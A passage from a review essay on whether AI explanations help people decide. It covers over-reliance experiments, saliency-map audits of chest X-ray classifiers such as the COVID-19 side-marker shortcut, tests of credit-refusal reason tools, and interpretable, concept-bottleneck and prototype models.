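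Their latest update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers about generative AI, with 1,955 results. Again, people with AI outperformed people alone ($g=0.53$) but did not outperform the better of people alone and AI alone ($g=-0.35$, from the 171 results that allowed this comparison). This time, the improvement over people alone was greater when the AI gave an explanation ($p=0.002$). They report no corresponding association for the comparison with the better of the two.

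The two findings may both be right. The earlier review covered mostly classifiers with explanations such as heatmaps and feature weights, whereas a generative model can write out a solution that teaches the reader something about the task. But the new association could also arise the way the loan officer's improvement did. When an AI is better than the person, any text that makes the person follow the AI's advice more often will raise their score. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review, so the coding of the studies may contain errors.

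*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a separate analysis of the 74 papers in the 2024 review, suggests that explanations may work better when people also find out whether their decisions were right. This is plausible because someone who sees the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany bad advice. A loan officer would learn slowly, however, because borrowers may take years to default and the officer never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

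### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people sensibly ignore explanations because reading one often takes almost as much effort as doing the task. On this view, over-reliance is a choice that depends on the effort and benefits involved, rather than an inevitable bias.

In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The studies varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a correct answer, and all three affected over-reliance. Explanations helped most when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. For example, if someone needs a minute to solve a maze but only ten seconds to follow a path drawn through it, the path makes checking worthwhile. If solving the maze also takes ten seconds, the path saves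 no time, and people who don't want to make an effort will accept the answer with or without it.

This account explains some of the negative results. A path through a maze lets the reader verify the answer, because a wrong path runs into a wall or ends in the wrong place. A heatmap on an X-ray shows which parts of the image the model used, but the doctor still has to diagnose the patient to know whether the model was right. A SHAP value for income also doesn't help a loan officer verify a prediction about whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld argued similarly in 2023 that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation.

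The effort of checking probably doesn't fully explain why people miss a model's mistakes. Attention seems to matter too. In the apartment experiments, checking took little effort because the weight on bathrooms was visible and the mistake was large, but people who saw the weights still missed the mistake more often than people who didn't.

### Helping the reader and describing the model

Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that an explanation could improve decisions without being faithful, and the maze explanations did so. The AI was simulated, so there was no trained model for the explanations to describe. They only had to help people see whether the answer was right, just as a teacher's worked solution can show that a pupil's answer is wrong without describing how the pupil got it.

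The apartment formulas, by contrast, were completely faithful, since they were the models, but people who saw them did not make better decisions and were worse at correcting a large mistake. The additive models were also completely faithful, but data scientists misread them. A faithful explanation does not help readers who fail to notice, understand or act on the important part.

Faithfulness matters more when the reader is checking whether the model relies on something it shouldn't. The heatmaps for Jabbour's biased models could expose the bias only if they showed what the models were responding to. A heatmap that highlighted the lungs instead would have looked more convincing but hidden the problem. Even the heatmaps that showed the problem did not protect most clinicians from it. Explanations used for this purpose therefore need to be tested separately on the model, to check that they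 are faithful, and with the people who will read them, to check that they help those readers notice the problem.

Researchers can also deliberately give people false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose doses for ten cases on their own, then with an AI's recommended dose, and then with an explanation in which the researchers had shuffled the features and their contributions. Nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. This tests whether doctors respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. But experts had first made sure that none of the shuffled items matched a plausible clinical situation, even a rare one, so doctors could reject them using medical knowledge alone. A harder test would use false explanations that make medical sense, which hospitals have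 most reason to worry about.

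## Audits and case reports from medicine and credit

Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with models they had deliberately biased. An auditor of a working classifier has to find unintended faults, and an explanation can help. The clearest example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several teams published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy.

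### A shortcut in COVID-19 classifiers

Oh and Jin's first case was an audit of such networks by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. To imitate the published systems, the team trained networks on COVID-positive images from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from one American hospital. The networks lost about half of their performance when tested on X-rays from new hospitals in Spain.

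The performance gap shows that the networks had learned something that did not transfer, but it doesn't show what. The Spanish X-rays could also have been harder to classify, because their labels came from laboratory tests and an infected patient can have normal-looking lungs, whereas papers tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tried counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they trained simpler models.

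Saliency maps, which suggest what the classifiers might be using, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the shoulders, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The team then trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but also added and removed side markers. These changes show how the two sets of images differ, but a classifier need not use every difference. The classifiers changed their predictions for the generated images, but each image contained several alterations, so this doesn't show which ones mattered.

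Swapping only the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by a factor of about a million and lowered its odds for the positive image by a factor of about 280. For comparison, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and the published p-value implies that only about four raised the negative image's odds more. In another test, moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, multiplied its odds by about 700.

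The explanation could have failed this test, but the figures come from very few images. They show that the network responds strongly to markers, but not how much of its overall accuracy depended on them. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, because half of that performance disappeared at the new hospitals and some of the rest probably came from patient positioning, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much positioning contributed.

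Better data collection removes some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked datasets with networks that each look for one kind of shortcut. It found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular open collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positive images from one of these three, BIMCV, and combined them with negative images from another Spanish collection. Networks trained on the combined images also performed poorly on data from elsewhere. Combining a clean collection with another can therefore introduce a shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that shortcuts are not specific to COVID-19 and that more data does not necessarily remove them.

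### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

DeGrave's maps were useful because anyone who reads X-rays knows that a side marker has nothing to do with a virus. Hospitals often hope to use heatmaps more routinely, by having a doctor check that the map covers the diseased area before trusting the prediction.

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays, and had other radiologists mark the same images as a human benchmark. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a later study of glaucoma, reports that GradCAM did better than the other methods, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. The gap was largest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes.

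*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applied Saporta's benchmark to two new networks. The highest point of the GradCAM map fell inside the marked area for 57.5 per cent of 520 findings with a convolutional network and 38.1 per cent with a transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point placed it inside that area 88.8 per cent of the time. Results can be worse for three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged that only 37 of 150 maps from a conventional network highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and that none pointed to its core.

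Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods in 2021 on X-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lungs, and every method failed at least one test. Networks trained to outline or box the abnormality located it better than any of the saliency methods. The team also tested the methods by randomising the classifiers' weights. Five of the eight failed this test on the collapsed-lung images and two on the pneumonia images. To measure repeatability, the team trained the same type of network more than once and compared the resulting maps. For most methods, the maps agreed less well than the outputs of the networks trained to locate disease.

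Poor repeatability and poor overlap are harder to interpret than a failed randomisation test. Heatmaps may differ between separately trained networks because the networks rely on different evidence, as with the electrocardiograms. A faithful heatmap will overlap poorly with a radiologist's markings if the network used a side marker instead of signs of disease.

An unfaithful heatmap can also score well. A program that ignored the network and always highlighted the middle of the chest would score very well on enlarged hearts, because an enlarged heart fills much of that area. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, GradCAM's hit rate with the convolutional network was 96.4 per cent for enlarged hearts at one site and 5.3 per cent for thickening of the lung lining at another. Target size probably explains part of the difference. Agreement with an expert therefore measures plausibility, and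 only an intervention can show whether the network used the highlighted area.

Some studies still use a heatmap's appearance to judge other tests of the heatmap. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* restored the highest-ranked parts of COVID-19 X-rays and recorded the network's output. GradCAM and XRAI, whose maps both looked neatly focused, scored 0.594 and 0.610, while restoring parts at random scored 0.683. The study recommends caution about the metric because its results conflicted with the look of the maps and with a related metric. The metric may well be flawed, but the maps could also have misrepresented the network, and their neat appearance is no evidence that they didn't.

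Masking everything outside the lungs before classification makes heatmaps look more sensible, but it doesn't remove every shortcut. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that used such masking. Its heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists consider important for COVID-19, yet the researchers still found signs of bias in the data. Masking removes side markers but leaves differences in sharpness or contrast within the lungs.

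### Convincing maps for wrong predictions

Heatmaps can highlight the right area even when the prediction is wrong, which limits their use to doctors for spotting errors. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, audited three networks on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, using 1,528 integrated-gradients maps. Even for correct predictions, the best network placed only 15.3 per cent of its attribution inside the boxes. When the networks named the wrong disease, the maps still highlighted abnormal regions more than chance would predict. For one network, 51.4 per cent of missed findings had maps that pointed to the right area, including every enlarged heart it missed.

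A network can highlight one disease and name another, so a doctor who sees a heatmap over a real abnormality may wrongly take it as support for the label beside it. Zain and colleagues conclude that a heatmap's overlap with a radiologist's box should not count as evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Their audit has limits, though none of them makes overlap a better sign of a correct diagnosis. It used one dataset with coarse boxes and left out three important findings, including collapsed lung. One of the networks also marginally failed the weight-randomisation test, so its maps may partly reflect what stands out in the image.

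Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a heatmap adds information beyond the network's own confidence. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings the networks reported were false alarms. To score each map, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. A uniform map scores 1, and a map that puts 80 per cent of its attribution in a chest region covering half the image scores 1.6.

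The table shows how well this score and the convolutional network's confidence separated its correct reports from its false alarms. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Hospital | Reports that were correct | Heatmap score | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 36.4% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 52.9% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 43.4% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmap score was useless for identifying errors at the first two hospitals and somewhat informative in Hanoi. To test whether it could improve on confidence alone, Chapagai and colleagues fitted an error detector on NIH patients with and without the score. Adding the score never improved the detector meaningfully and made it worse in Hanoi. Concentrated maps were slightly more common among errors at NIH, so the detector associated them with errors, but in Hanoi they were more common among correct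 predictions.

Much of this reversal probably came from the mix of diseases. Suppose reports of enlarged hearts always have concentrated maps, and most of these reports are correct in one hospital but wrong in another. Concentrated maps will then go with correct reports in the first hospital and with errors in the second, even if they don't help tell correct reports of enlarged hearts from false ones. Within a single disease, the heatmap score typically separated correct reports from false ones about as well as guessing, at both NIH and Hanoi.

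For this type of network, there is also a mathematical reason to expect little from the map. Before GradCAM removes negative values, and apart from a constant scale, the map $M$ satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v}M(u,v)=HW\,(z-b),$$

where $H\times W$ is the number of positions in the map, $z$ is the network's score for the disease and $b$ is a constant. The map therefore spreads the score over the image without measuring anything new about how strong the evidence is. It could still have helped by showing where the evidence lies, but a confident false alarm usually rests on something in the chest, just as a correct report does.

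Checking for attribution anywhere in the chest is crude, and a radiologist might notice details that the score ignores. The result from Chapagai and colleagues is strong evidence against an automatic alarm based on this score. They did not test readers, so it is weaker evidence about what a careful expert could learn from the map.

### Testing performance first

In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reassure anyone about a prediction for an individual patient. A heatmap shows where the network found evidence but not what it found there. Doctors who see a highlighted patch of lung may assume that the network recognised the cloudy area they would have looked for, even if it actually responded to the edge of the heart. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended that hospitals rely instead on thorough validation of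 a model's performance. Doctors already prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it works, although researchers only partly understand how.

The results from Stanford support them. The convolutional network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above most others, but the threshold chosen at NIH was so wrong for Stanford that the network detected only 0.8 per cent of cases, or one in 121. A hospital can discover this without a heatmap by comparing predictions with diagnoses in a local sample, and can then change the threshold.

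Outcome testing is weaker when the same shortcut works at every test site, as in Oh and Jin's second case. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can reliably recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at every site, a network that relies partly on sex will look accurate everywhere.

The pneumonia model has the same problem, since the low risk it predicts for asthma patients could be accurate at any hospital that treated them aggressively. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions might reveal the harm, but only after some patients had received too little care. Someone who noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk could stop the model from being used before then.

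Ghassemi and colleagues are therefore right that a hospital deciding whether to trust a model's output should look first at the model's performance. The heatmap studies give it little reason to rely on a heatmap instead. An explanation is more useful for deciding which further tests to run. DeGrave's saliency maps led to the marker swap and helped identify differences between data sources that researchers should eliminate before validating the model again.

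### Do the reasons for refusing credit change the score?

A hospital can leave out the heatmap, but an American lender must give reasons for refusing credit even if it has no good way to find them. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab to test tools that generate these reasons. At the time, they knew of no other independent public evaluation of its kind.

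One study used credit-bureau data from across the United States to train simple models with few features and complex models with hundreds. It then selected 3,000 people whom one complex model gave more than a 10 per cent chance of default, the study's threshold for refusal. Five companies' tools and four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME named the four features that contributed most to each person's refusal.

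Blattner and Spiess had no correct list to compare these with, so they used two indirect tests. First, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse that applicant as well. Second, they changed the four features in the original applicant's favour and recorded whether the predicted risk fell below the threshold.

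| Features named by | Similar applicants approved, complex models | Approved after changes, complex models | Similar applicants approved, logistic regression | Approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions towards refusal | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good explanation tool should have a low figure for similar applicants and a high one after changes. On complex models, SHAP did comparatively well, while LIME barely beat random choice. On logistic regression, a simple model, SHAP did better on one test and LIME on the other.

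The comparison isn't entirely fair to LIME, because two of the three LIME tools ranked features by the size of their contribution regardless of direction. They could therefore name a long credit history as a reason for refusal when it had helped the applicant. Among SHAP tools that ranked features the same way, the figure for similar applicants rose to between 15 and 24 per cent. A lender could choose a good method and still send misleading letters because of how it ranked the features.

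Each test can also pass a false explanation or fail a true one. Suppose a refusal letter cites missed payments, but the model uses postcode, and people with missed payments tend to live in the same postcodes. Most of the applicant's neighbours in the first test would share her postcode, so the model would refuse them too and the false explanation would pass. Changing only the missed payments would expose the error. Blattner and Spiess also changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones, to see whether the tools could tell them apart. On complex models, the features that SHAP named by contribution towards refusal always had more effect than their correlates, while LIME's did so 56 per cent of the time.

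Even with the best tool, changing all four features won approval for only 15 per cent of applicants assessed by the complex models. The other letters could still have been accurate, because the four features might have been the most important of several hundred and yet had too little effect to change the decision. With SHAP, the changes lowered the predicted risk of default by an average of 4 percentage points, so an applicant's risk might fall from 22 per cent to about 18 per cent and still be well above the threshold. Blattner and Spiess also changed the features in isolation, whereas someone who stops missing payments would improve several related entries in a credit file at once. The changes won approval more often with some of the companies' own models, in one case for more than a third of applicants.

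The reasons for a refusal are still a poor guide to getting a loan. In a separate exercise, the companies looked for changes that would win approval within a year. For complex models, the changes often failed to reverse the refusal unless they were very numerous or unrealistically large. A borrower might also undo the benefit of a change, for example by paying off a credit card with a personal loan. Refused applicants could easily mistake an accurate list of reasons for advice, so lenders would do better to separate the two in their letters.

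The study tested features inside the models, not the letters applicants receive. Its data provider had hidden many feature names, so nobody could translate the features into the broad phrases lenders use. That translation could introduce further errors, especially when it reduces hundreds of features to four phrases.

More recently, Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) reported that the company's own experiment validated the accuracy of its tool's explanations. Zest AI also took part in the FinRegLab project, which concealed which results belonged to which company. The company's test may be sound, but because it sells the tool, a lender would have good reason to want someone else to repeat the test. The same paper argues against competitors who want lenders to use interpretable models instead.

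### Models that people can read

In the best-known argument for interpretable models, a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation always matched the black box, Rudin argued, it would be equivalent to the model, and a lender could use it instead. If it doesn't always match, it is wrong for some applicants, who have no way to know that theirs is wrong. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches the model.

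Rudin's argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model with a simpler one. A narrower claim, such as that an income of £45,000 would have changed the decision, can be exactly true without reproducing the model. But most of the reasons in refusal letters come from methods such as SHAP, and for those her worry is justified.

Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of missed payments. One such model predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Rudin reported that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. Anyone reading the rules can also see that the prediction depends on sex,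 so a defendant's lawyer could object to it.

In the original pneumonia project in the 1990s, a neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) A separate program that learned readable rules from the same data revealed the pattern with asthma. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they chose logistic regression because they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

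In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem using an additive model with a curve for each feature and a small chart for some pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. The curves showed that asthma and a history of heart disease or chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Doctors could delete or redraw those parts of the model, but they still had to recognise that the curves were dangerous. Some data scientists in Kaur's study explained away similar suspicious curves.

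Comparisons on other tabular data generally support Rudin, with some exceptions. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared several kinds of additive model with common black-box models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That year, Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a large pretrained network, outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. An interpretable model that matches a random forest may still perform worse than the best available method.

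Comparing the accuracy of simple and complex models can mislead when they use different numbers of features, as in the credit models Blattner and Spiess tested. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.871, and logistic regression had 0.820 with far fewer features. The companies' models included an ensemble of linear models and a version of XGBoost in which each feature can push the risk in only one direction. Blattner and Spiess don't say which scores belong to these two models, but no company model scored below 0.844. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from the number of features rather than the form of the model. Adding features would probably make the logistic regression more accurate but harder to read.

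### Concepts and prototypes in images

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to X-rays, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Researchers have tried to build networks that decide through steps people can understand.

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint in a knee X-ray. It then predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and see how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks.

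The final step is readable, but an ordinary deep network still predicts the concepts. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues applied saliency methods to such models and found that the concepts did not correspond to meaningful parts of the image. Mahinpei and colleagues showed the same year that a concept's value can also carry hidden information. For example, the network might give the probability of bone spurs as 0.91 for patients from one hospital and 0.93 for patients from another. A doctor would read both as "bone spurs present", but the final step could use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. Rounding every concept to yes or no would remove such differences, but it can reduce accuracy if the experts' list of concepts is incomplete.

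Prototype models explain a prediction by comparison. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019, identifies a bird by matching parts of the photograph to parts of training photographs, such as a particular head or wing. The explanation is faithful in that the network does calculate its answer from these similarities. But the reader sees only two pictures, not the internal activations that the network compares. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that noise too faint to see could make a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly, and that compressing a photograph could change which prototypes the network matched it to. When Kim and colleagues asked people to rate the matches in 2022, the ratings often differed from the network's. A radiologist shown two similar patches of lung would have the same difficulty, because the network might have matched them on the contrast of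 the scan, while the radiologist would assume it had matched them on the disease.
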